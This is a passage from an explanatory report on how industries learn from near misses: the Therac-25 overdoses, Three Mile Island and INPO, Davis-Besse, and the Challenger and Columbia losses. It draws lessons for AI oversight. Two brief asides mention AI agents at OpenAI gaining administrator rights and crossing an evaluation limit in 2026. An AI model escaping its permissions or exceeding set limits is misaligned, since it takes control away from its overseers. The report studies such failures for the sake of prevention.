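At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back up, changed the entry to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom of the screen. She was experienced and did this in less than eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam, and during most of that time the software did not detect changes to the prescription.

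The part of the program that set the beam therefore kept the settings for X-rays, while another part read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The software did not compare the two. The screen displayed the corrected prescription as verified, and the patient received the strong beam without the target and filter. The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. It was a race condition, in which the result depends on the order in which parts of a program finish.

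The second Yakima overdose came from a different part of the program. Before treatment, the software repeatedly ran a set-up routine that added one to a counter. The software checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. On 17 January 1987 the operator apparently gave the command to leave the alignment position just as the counter returned to zero. The beam came on at full strength with only the mirror in its path.

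If the timing of the command was random, each one had roughly a 1 in 256 chance of coinciding with a skipped check. A tester could have given the command 100 times and still had a 68% chance of seeing nothing wrong. AECL's simple correction was to have the software set the counter to a fixed number instead of adding to it. Correcting the Tyler fault would not have fixed this one, and Leveson and Turner conclude more generally that there will always be another bug.

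The Therac-20 allows a direct comparison because its software also contained the Tyler fault. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began using it. After hearing about Tyler, he found that certain ways of editing a prescription triggered the same bug. Separate circuits on his machine kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt. The blown fuses had been near misses that looked like a nuisance. The reused software's good record was partly due to hardware protection that AECL removed in the Therac-25.

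### How independent protection came about

After the second Tyler overdose, Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done. They eventually found that Malfunction 54 depended on the speed of editing, and Hager practised until he could produce it at will. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce it, Hager explained that he had to type faster. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads. Until then, the company had denied that an overdose was possible. Anyone with a Therac-25 could now test whether a change to the machine prevented one.

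AECL first responded by writing to users, telling them to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape over its contacts. The letter did not mention overdoses. On 2 May 1986 the FDA declared the machine defective, objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, and required AECL to notify users again and submit a corrective action plan.

Users had begun to exchange information among themselves. At their first group meeting, in the summer of 1986, they complained about how little AECL had told them, and its representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours. Some clinics had already added their own protection, including Vancouver, which had installed an interlock that AECL called redundant.

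AECL's first plan, in June 1986, included a circuit that would shut off the beam without relying on the software. But the FDA could not approve the plan because AECL had not described the software and its tests in enough detail, and the two were still discussing it the following year. Meanwhile, hospitals kept treating patients under the interim instructions. When the January overdose happened at Yakima, AECL had not yet installed the changes it had proposed after Tyler. An FDA report quotes AECL's quality assurance manager as saying that those changes would have prevented the overdose.

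In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine. The FDA also demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable, since it no longer trusted software alone. At a meeting in March, users, regulators and AECL agreed on a list of changes in one day. The FDA kept checking the evidence as well as the plan, and one reviewer noticed that test results meant to show that the Tyler correction worked appeared to show the opposite. AECL said that a technician had filled in the form wrongly and agreed to repeat the test.

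The final plan, from July 1987, corrected the known bugs and added a circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse. The old protection had required three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a massive overdose. AECL also installed the independent turntable sensor that Hamilton's consultant had recommended almost two years earlier. A later code inspection found no errors in two critical functions but provided little confidence in them, so AECL added interlocks for those too.

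### What a corrective action has to show

A corrective action requires investigators to reproduce the failure, show that the change stops it, and add protection that works even if they have misunderstood the cause. The Hamilton repair met none of these requirements. Hager's work made the first two possible for the Tyler fault. The third is easy to neglect once investigators have found a convincing bug. OpenAI's July repair also lacked this protection, because it closed the known route to administrator rights but not the other ways out.

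An independent safeguard has to respond to the danger itself, or it may only prevent a repeat of the last accident. A turntable interlock would probably have prevented the second Yakima overdose, but it might not have prevented those at Tyler, where the turntable had moved to the position the operator requested but the beam was wrong. The single-pulse circuit covers both cases because it measures the radiation, whatever fault produced it.

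Some failures cannot be reproduced, and keeping a machine out of use until someone reproduces the failure can also harm patients who need treatment. That is a reason to rely more heavily on the third test and to tell users that the cause is still unknown. If Yakima's physicists had been told this, they would have had good reason to suspect the machine when their first patient came back with a burn.

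## Nuclear power: the warning before Three Mile Island and the system built after it

AECL did not understand the Therac-25's fault until a hospital physicist told its engineers how to reproduce it. By contrast, two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), an American maker of nuclear reactors, correctly described a danger more than a year before it destroyed a reactor. But the company never passed their advice to the people running the plants.

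The accident happened on 28 March 1979 at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, a very similar sequence of events at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a B&W reactor, had ended without serious harm.

### The same failure at two plants

The water that cools such a reactor is between 500 and 600 degrees Fahrenheit, far above its usual boiling point. It stays liquid because a connected tank, the pressurizer, keeps it under high pressure. In *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979), John Kemeny, who chaired the presidential inquiry into the accident, compared this to a pressure cooker. A relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opens when the pressure gets too high and should then close again. If it sticks open, cooling water escapes until operators close the block valve,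 a second valve in the same pipe.

| Step | Davis-Besse, September 1977 | Three Mile Island, March 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| First fault | A false signal closes a valve that supplies water to a steam generator | The main feedwater pumps stop |
| Reactor power | 9% | 97% |
| Relief valve | Opens nine times, then sticks open | Opens once and sticks open |
| Instruments | Pressure falls while the pressurizer's water level rises | The same |
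| Emergency cooling | Starts automatically; operators stop it | Starts automatically; operators cut it back within about five minutes |
| Block valve closed | After about 20 minutes | After 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Result | No serious damage | About half the core melts |

The rising water level misled both crews. With the relief valve open, the pressure dropped so far that water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The gauge therefore showed plenty of water while the reactor was losing it. No instrument at Three Mile Island showed the level around the core itself. Operators had also learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. So they reduced the flow from the emergency pumps. A light on the control panel added to the confusion because it went out when the relief valve received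 the signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed.

The difference in power level explains much of the difference in outcome. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay, and the amount of heat depends on the power at which the reactor had been running. Three Mile Island had been running at nearly eleven times Davis-Besse's power, and its valve stayed open seven times as long. Davis-Besse was also a new plant whose fuel had built up little radioactive material. Its crew made the same mistake but had time to correct it, so the good outcome was not evidence that the operators' training was adequate.

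### Where the warnings stalled

Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer, investigated the Davis-Besse event. On 1 November 1977 he wrote to several managers, suggesting that the company tell its customers when operators could safely turn off the emergency pumps. The only written reply defended the operators' actions, given how B&W had trained them.

In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed B&W's analysis of emergency cooling, raised the matter more forcefully. He wrote that if Davis-Besse had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, and he proposed telling operators to leave the pumps running until the water was safely below boiling point. His memo, written 13 months before the accident, was correct about both the danger and the remedy.

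The department that dealt with customers was reasonably concerned that if the pumps kept running, they might fill the whole system and force water out through valves designed for steam. In August 1978 a manager there asked B&W's engineering side to settle the question. By March 1979 he still had no answer that settled it, so no instruction went out. B&W had not rejected Dunn's advice, but no one had a deadline for answering the manager's question.

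*Report Of The President's Commission* (1979) concluded that both B&W and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had disregarded warnings before the accident at Three Mile Island. In January 1978 an NRC official had pointed out that operators might wrongly stop the pumps in an event of this kind. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, had independently worked out why the water level would mislead them, and his analysis reached both B&W and the NRC. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at B&W plants before the accident, but B&W did not tell its customers. Neither B&W nor the NRC instructed the plants to keep the pumps running in such an event.

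The GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which congressional auditors reviewed eight investigations, found that the NRC had long known about many of the deficiencies behind the accident. It had considered most of them unimportant because its licensing approach concentrated on a reactor's design. A federal rule, Part 21, required suppliers to report serious safety defects, and in the autumn of 1979 the NRC investigated whether B&W had broken it (*Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*). Dunn's warning did not get through by the usual reporting route, and one reason may be that a missing instruction is harder to recognise as a defect than a cracked pipe.

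The best available evidence on whether the instruction would have prevented the accident comes from Crystal River, a B&W plant in Florida. On 26 February 1980, eleven months after Three Mile Island, an electrical fault there opened the relief valve and held it open, and about 70% of one set of instruments stopped working or gave false readings. The operator left the emergency pumps running because he decided he did not have enough information to justify stopping them. The system filled with water, a safety valve lifted, and about 43,000 gallons spilled into the containment building, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). B&W's customer department had feared such a spill, but the core survived. The comparison is imperfect because every operator in the country had heard of Three Mile Island by then, and Crystal River's crew would have been unusually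 alert.

### INPO and the duty to correct

The presidential commission wanted the industry to collect and analyse experience from every plant. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reached a similar conclusion and assigned the job to both the utilities and the regulator.

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in December 1979. Its analysts screen event reports from American and foreign plants for the few that matter elsewhere and send those to all members. The most serious reports carry recommendations that every plant has to address. INPO's teams visit each plant roughly every two years to check whether it has done so. These checks go further than the information-sharing agreement among AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum. Under INPO's system, a warning like Dunn's would no longer depend on one manufacturer's internal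 mail.

INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential. This encourages frankness and lets the institute criticise a plant's managers bluntly, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the system works. Plants have a financial reason to listen, since the industry's insurer takes INPO's ratings into account. Even so, INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

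Nuclear plants had a legal duty to correct faults before the accident. Criterion XVI, part of the quality rules in Appendix B to the NRC's reactor regulations (10 CFR 50), dates from 1970. It requires plants to promptly identify and correct all "conditions adverse to quality", such as failures and defective equipment. If a condition is significant, the plant must also find the cause, act "to preclude repetition", and report the cause and the action to the appropriate managers. The requirement resembles the corrective-action clause of ISO/IEC 42001 but is legally binding. It also applies to suppliers. The NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists inspections that led to notices under Criterion XVI, including one at the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse in June 2024.

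Before the accident, the quality rules in Appendix B applied only to equipment that the NRC classed as safety-related. The President's Commission noted that the relief valve and the block valve behind it were both left out of this class, each because the other was there. After the accident, the NRC gave high priority to extending the rules to all equipment important to safety, at an estimated cost of about $22 million.

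A second weakness is the word "significant". The plant's own staff usually make the first judgment of how serious a condition is, and if they rate it low, nobody has to look for the cause.

### Estimating how close an event came

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme measures how close an event came to damaging a reactor core. A committee reviewing the NRC's risk studies had recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, but the agency set up the programme only afterwards.

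Analysts start from the reports that plants must file after certain events. In 2024 they received 165 reports and screened out 141 as clearly minor. They studied the other 24 and found nine precursors, and an inspection uncovered a tenth that was not in any of the reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

For an event that disturbs a running reactor, analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the probability given what went wrong. In a computer model of that plant, they treat everything that went wrong as certain. Equipment that worked keeps its ordinary chance of failing, since it might not work next time. They then add up the probabilities of all the combinations of further failures that would end in core damage.

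At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, for example, a main transformer failed and caught fire on 21 March 2024, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire also damaged a transformer that should have supplied half of the safety equipment from the grid, so a diesel generator took over. For a time, too much feedwater cooled the reactor, and the falling pressure triggered the signal for emergency injection. The pressure recovered before the pumps delivered any water.

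The NRC put the probability of core damage at 6 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 170,000. Its full model contains many combinations, but two invented ones that add up to the same total show how the calculation works.

| Route to core damage | Calculation | As it happened | If the diesel had also failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All feedwater fails, then the backup cooling fails | 1 in 10,000 × 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
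| The diesel fails, then all remaining cooling fails | 2% × 5 in 100,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Waterford's threshold for this type of event was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, the estimated probability of core damage after a permanent loss of both normal feedwater and the condenser that removes heat from the steam. The fire did not reach that threshold, so it was not a precursor. In the hypothetical example, a diesel failure would have raised the total to three times the threshold.

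The programme also rates faults that lie hidden until someone finds them. It calculates how much each fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted, and counts the fault as a precursor if the increase was at least one in a million. In October 2024 a diesel generator at Waterford failed a 24-hour test. The NRC preliminarily classed this as a precursor with an exposure of 94 days, although the generator had not been needed in an emergency during that time. Analysts also look for periods when two such faults overlapped, because together they can be far more dangerous than either alone.

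This search can miss important warnings or rank them too low. Plants do not usually have to report the failure of one of several redundant units, so a dangerous overlap of failures can escape notice. In the NRC's later calculations, Davis-Besse's stuck valve of 1977 scored 10⁻³, while a loss of feedwater at the Rancho Seco plant in California in March 1978 scored 3 × 10⁻¹, three hundred times higher. A list of events ranked by these scores in early 1979 would have had Davis-Besse's valve near the bottom. Kelly and Dunn saw its importance because they asked why the operators had turned off the pumps, and that reason applied to every B&W plant.

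### Did serious events become rarer?

The NRC calls an event a significant precursor if the probability of core damage, or the increase in that probability, is at least 10⁻³. The table counts the events on the programme's list that meet this threshold. The list leaves out Three Mile Island because the core there was damaged. The last column sums the individual estimates to give the number of core-damage accidents these events might have been expected to cause.

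| Period | Significant precursors | Per year | Sum of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1979 | 21 | 7 | 0.43 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.044 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.011 |
| 2000 to mid-2024 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.006 |

Rancho Seco accounts for most of the first sum, but without it the sum would still be 0.13 in just three years. Chance is a poor explanation for the decline. If significant precursors had kept occurring at random at the 1980s rate, the probability of three or fewer in a decade would have been about 0.2%. Relief valves still stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1985 and at Turkey Point in Florida in 1986, but both times the operators closed the block valve.

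The feedback system's share of this improvement is harder to establish. INPO, the NRC's new rules, better simulators and better control-room instruments all arrived within a few years and affected every plant, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. Many reactors were also new in the late 1970s, and their early faults would have become rarer anyway as staff gained experience. The measure has changed too. The NRC introduced its present style of screening in 1988, has revised the criteria since, and has included earthquakes in all its plant models only since the end of 2017.

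Recent figures are even less conclusive. The NRC counted 74 precursors of all sizes from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period, and found no statistically significant increase in any category. It takes this as a sign that the plants' risk management and its own oversight are effective. But with about seven precursors a year, a moderate deterioration could easily go undetected. Two of the 74 events accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of events is also a poor measure of the danger. Diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in three years, which equals the programme's record.

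When inspectors traced a precursor to a plant's poor performance, the most common causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective-action programmes. Plants were still having trouble with corrective action more than fifty years after Criterion XVI began requiring it.

### Davis-Besse in 2002

The only significant precursor since 2000 happened at Davis-Besse, which appears seven times on the NRC's list. In March 2002, a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes through which control rods enter the reactor, moved unexpectedly while workers were repairing it. Beside it they found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, which was more than six inches thick. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole.

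The cause was boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through cracks in the nozzle for years, and the acid it left behind had eaten into the steel. There were plenty of signs:

- Staff found boric acid deposits on the lid during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000, and by 2000 some were the colour of rust.
- From the late 1990s, acid deposits repeatedly clogged the coolers that circulate air around the reactor.
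- From 1999, fine rust particles blocked filters on the plant's radiation monitors, and staff had to change them more and more often.

Staff used the corrective-action programme to report these problems, but they treated each one separately, cleaning the coolers, replacing the filters and removing the deposits they could reach. They attributed the acid on the lid to leaking joints above it, a known and less serious fault, and left some of it in place, so nobody could inspect the metal underneath. In 1990, engineers had proposed cutting larger openings for inspection and cleaning, but managers repeatedly postponed the work.

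The industry's warning system had also worked. The NRC had told plants in 1988 that boric acid could badly corrode reactor steel, and French engineers had found cracked nozzles in 1991. When dangerous cracks were found at the Oconee plant in South Carolina in 2001, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of that year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling shutdown, on 30 March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then accepted a compromise. FirstEnergy brought the shutdown forward to 16 February and promised temporary precautions, such as putting off maintenance on the emergency injection pumps. NIRS (2002), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, published a critical account of the deal. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's losses had strongly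 influenced the NRC's decision.

Unlike the plants in 1978, Davis-Besse had received the information by 2002, but the plant failed to find the cause. FirstEnergy's own investigation blamed managers for putting production first and doing the minimum the rules required. The NRC's review found that the plant, the industry and the agency itself had all failed to follow up on relevant experience.

The safety indicators gave no warning either. The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and the corrosion could not be counted among the precursors until someone found it. The agency then rated it, together with other emergency cooling faults found around the same time, at 6 × 10⁻³. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 operating reactors in its highest category for 2025. The reliability of such ratings is limited by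 how well a plant's staff recognise the problems they find.

Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years. FirstEnergy replaced the reactor's lid and many managers, and reorganised the corrective-action programme. The NRC required outside assessments of that programme and of the plant's safety culture every year for five years after the restart. In 2003 it ordered regular inspections of the lids at all similar reactors, which served as an extent check. It proposed a fine of $5.45 million in 2005, and later added safety culture to its routine oversight.

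The new lid, which came from an unfinished plant in Michigan, left the underlying weakness in place because its nozzles were made of the same crack-prone alloy as the old ones. In 2010, when the lid had been in operation for only about six years, inspectors found cracks in two dozen nozzles before any serious corrosion began. FirstEnergy installed another lid in 2011, with nozzles made of a more resistant alloy.

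## The space shuttle: known faults accepted flight after flight

Staff at Davis-Besse saw the signs of corrosion for years but did not realise what they meant. At NASA, the US space agency, engineers knew that hot gas was damaging a critical seal on the space shuttle. They measured the damage after each flight, discussed it at formal reviews and cleared the next launch. On 28 January 1986 the seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Seventeen years later, a different fault that NASA had also learned to accept destroyed Columbia and killed its crew.

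### The joint and its O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each was a stack of steel cases connected at what NASA called field joints, and another joint attached the nozzle. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint, and putty was supposed to keep the hot gas away from them. At ignition, pressure would push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

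In 1977 engineers pumped high-pressure water into a booster case and found that the joint opened when it should have closed, which could leave the second O-ring out of contact with the metal. A January 1978 memo from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found no reply to that memo or to a second one a year later.

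In December 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring could not be relied on and reclassified the field joint as having no backup. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so senior managers waived the requirement the following March. Several of them later testified that they had still expected the second ring to work in nearly every case.

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The table lists the main findings of erosion and the classifications that the Rogers Commission traced through NASA's flight reviews.

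| Launch | Erosion in inches, and other damage | How NASA classified it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Field joint, 0.053 | Not discussed at the next flight's reviews |
| February 1984 | Field joint, 0.040; nozzle joint, 0.039 | "Acceptable" |
| August 1984 | Field joint, 0.028; nozzle joint, 0.046, with soot behind the first ring | "Allowable" |
| January 1985 | Field joint, 0.038; gas passes the first ring in four joints | "Acceptable risk" |
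| 12 April 1985 | Nozzle joint, 0.068 | Not mentioned in any review the commission found |
| 29 April 1985 | Nozzle joint, 0.171 on the first ring, which never sealed, and 0.032 on the second | Launch constraint at Marshall; "closed" at headquarters |
| August 1985 | Nozzle joint, 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| October 1985 | Nozzle joint, 0.075; gas passes the first ring in two field joints | "Within previously accepted experience" |
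| November 1985 | Nozzle joint, 0.039; gas passes the first ring | "No 61-B flight anomalies" (61-B was the flight's number) |

The judgment that the erosion was "acceptable" relied on a calculation from March 1984. Thiokol estimated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test, which left a margin of about 5%. The calculation assumed that the first ring would seal. Thirteen months later, one failed to seal and lost 0.171 inches.

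### The launch constraint of 1985

After inspectors found that damage in June 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint remained until engineers had made a fix and determined that it worked, or had good reason to conclude that the problem would not occur on the next flight. The first route amounts to a corrective action followed by an effectiveness check.

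Mulloy then waived the constraint for six launches in a row. It had been written to stop flights, but he told the Rogers Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the flight review to show that the damage was still within earlier experience. NASA required Marshall to report constraints to the managers of the whole shuttle programme, but apparently neither they nor headquarters knew about this one. Mulloy, who had imposed the constraint, could therefore waive it without convincing anyone above him.

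Marshall did make one change, to the prelaunch leak check, in which technicians pumped gas between the two rings. At the old pressure, putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so Marshall doubled the pressure for the nozzle joint. But higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and these holes focused hot gas on the rings in flight. As the pressure rose in two stages, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage went from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and Mulloy knew the check could cause such holes, but they accepted more damage in return for a better test of whether the ring would seal.

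The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint, not the field joint, where a leak later destroyed Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not imposed one on the field joint too, since the failed prediction for one joint cast doubt on the similar prediction for the other. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the higher-pressure leak check.

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, drafted a request that gave 17 reasons for closing the problem, although his team was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 somebody at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy called this entry a mistake and testified that it was why the constraint did not come up in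 Challenger's flight review. But the last stage of that review, at headquarters, had taken place on 15 January, eight days before the entry. Challenger launched on 28 January with no recorded waiver of the constraint.

An earlier request had not delayed any flights either. In April 1984 headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints, but it filed the request outside the flight review, so the work did not have to be finished before a launch. The answer came in August 1985, after nine more flights.

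### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger decision for years and described what she found as the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept events that are not supposed to happen. The O-ring record shows how this works:

1. Engineers find damage that the design does not allow.
2. They analyse it and conclude that some margin remains, so the next flight goes ahead.
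3. The flight returns safely, and the damage becomes part of the "experience base".
4. Reviewers compare the next damage with that experience instead of with the original design.

The standard can slip with each flight without anyone deciding to lower it, because each decision differs only slightly from the last. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette". OpenAI's responders may have made a similar judgement in June 2026, when they let an evaluation continue after its agents had crossed a limit without much visible damage.

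It may be safe to fly with a fault that engineers understand and have tested at its worst. But NASA and Thiokol did not fully understand how the joint sealed, and a test in 1985 had shown that the rings responded much more slowly in the cold. A ring lost contact with the moving metal for 2.4 seconds at 75 degrees Fahrenheit, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned against flying because extreme cold was forecast. Challenger's joints were at about 31 degrees when it launched. Managers had looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and had seen no pattern. Across all earlier flights, field joints had been damaged on all four launches at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones (the boosters from one of those were lost at sea). If temperature had made no difference, the chance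 that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 0.4%.

### What a run of safe flights can rule out

Challenger's final launch followed 24 successful shuttle flights. The table shows how likely such a run would be at different levels of risk, assuming the risk is the same on every flight. The last column gives the likelihood of the 87 successful flights between the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

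| True risk of losing the shuttle on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of 87 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 92% |

After 24 safe flights, one can be 95% confident only that the risk of losing a shuttle was below about 12% per flight, or roughly one loss in every eight or nine flights. That is too few flights to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000.

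Even this is too generous, because it assumes that the risk was constant. Little can be learned about a launch at 31 degrees from warm flights, or about what happens when a ring burns from flights without erosion. The damage measurements were far more informative than the count of safe landings. One ring with 0.171 inches missing was enough to refute the prediction of 0.090.

### Foam before Columbia

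The shuttle's external tank held extremely cold liquid fuel, and a layer of foam kept ice from forming on it. Fragile tiles protected the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew, from the heat of re-entry. Even a thumbnail could mark them, so NASA's design rules forbade the tank to shed debris. Yet after the first flight in 1981, workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA gradually came to treat strikes by foam from the tank as a maintenance problem to fix between flights.

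Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand near the front attachment between tank and orbiter. NASA first saw this ramp lose foam in 1983, and it closed the case after repairing the orbiter's tiles. The closure documents mention no correction of the foam. After the second loss, in 1990, engineers made small holes in nearby foam to release trapped gas, but the board's later experiments suggested that the foam might be coming off for other reasons. After the third, in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another said that foam loss was not a safety issue. NASA did not notice two more losses, in 1992 and 1994, until the board had it search its old images.

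NASA's definition of an accepted risk required the threat to be understood and unlikely to recur. Foam loss met neither condition. It kept happening, and the first finding in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* is that NASA did not fully understand what caused it.

On 7 October 2002 the bipod ramp on Atlantis's tank lost a piece about a foot long, which gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, which would have required managers to solve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction, although they had classified every earlier bipod ramp loss they knew of as an anomaly.

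The action on the foam loss was due on 5 December, but the next launch was planned for 10 November. NASA later moved the due date past the planned return of Columbia, which was to fly after that, so two crews would fly before anyone had to report the cause. Because the foam loss was treated only as an action, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's flight review, and the review documents do not mention it.

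Managers justified the November flight by noting that foam had caused no serious damage in 112 flights. But most of those flights provided no evidence of what a large piece of bipod foam might do. The relevant evidence came from six bipod foam losses, two of which had not yet been discovered. Even if each loss had carried a one-in-three chance of disaster, there would have been a 9% chance of getting through all six safely. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam on the next flight. The office left out three known losses and counted the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam. The board estimated that bipod foam was lost on about one flight in ten.

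Foam from the same ramp struck Columbia's left wing on 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after lift-off. Five days later Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team and had attended the review that accepted the earlier rationale for flying, wrote that it "was lousy then and still is". NASA had asked the crew of Atlantis to inspect the damage in orbit after a debris strike in 1988, but this time managers declined to have the crew look or to request images. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the orbiter broke up.

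### Which reforms had weakened

NASA did not fly the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger. It redesigned the booster joint, and no joint destroyed another shuttle. The changes to the organisation did not last as well.

The Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office with "direct authority" throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

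Other safeguards decayed. During the 1990s the shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA cut staff and handed some safety oversight to contractors. Schedule pressure also returned. By late 2002 managers were trying to launch ten flights in under 16 months so that a section of the International Space Station would fly on 19 February 2004. Headquarters sent them a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, but found only "the vestiges" of one.

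A critical assessment published by SpaceRef found the same pressure after Columbia. It argues that NASA committed to an early return to flight before it clearly understood the physics of foam loss.

### Culture, schedule or misconduct?

According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, the Rogers Commission argued that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and that they neither told senior officials nor acted promptly. Some evidence strongly supports this. After the cold flight of January 1985, Mulloy's 18-page analysis for one review mentioned low temperature as a danger, but the version for headquarters was a single page that left temperature out.

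Vaughan set out to test for misconduct, which she defined as rule violations, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She concluded that staff were following the rules of their culture, in which waivers were an ordinary procedure. Concealment does not explain everything that happened. In January 1985, Mulloy himself urgently demanded a full history of the erosion. Headquarters also let the flights continue after receiving a briefing in August that the commission considered detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight.

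Vaughan's account explains the repeated acceptance of damage more convincingly than it explains the failure to tell senior managers about the launch constraint, because NASA's written rules required them to be told.

Those who stress the schedule can accept much of her account. Feynman argued that engineers often could not keep up with the launch schedule, so people relaxed the criteria, often with arguments that seemed logical. In 2002, further delay would have kept a space station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit and put the February 2004 date at risk. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the Columbia board found stronger support for the workforce's view that there was.

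The remedy depends on why NASA kept accepting the faults. If managers hid what they knew, NASA should discipline them and protect the engineers who object. If the schedule drove the decisions, NASA needs fewer flights or more money. If the culture was at fault, new managers will pick up the same habits, so reviewers must go back to comparing damage with the original design, and NASA must make waivers harder to renew.

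NASA had appointed new directors at three centres after Challenger, yet the pattern returned with Columbia, which suggests that replacing people was not enough. The two accidents cannot be used to separate the effects of culture from those of schedule, because both problems were present each time. Someone outside the programme with the power to refuse a waiver would have helped in either case, and in 1986 the Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office with that kind of independence.

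## Aviation: shared warnings and the 737 MAX

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514, a Boeing 727, flew into Mount Weather in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles from Dulles airport near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The shuttle's managers had the warnings about the O-rings and the foam in their own files, but the crew of flight 514 lacked a warning that pilots at another airline already had.

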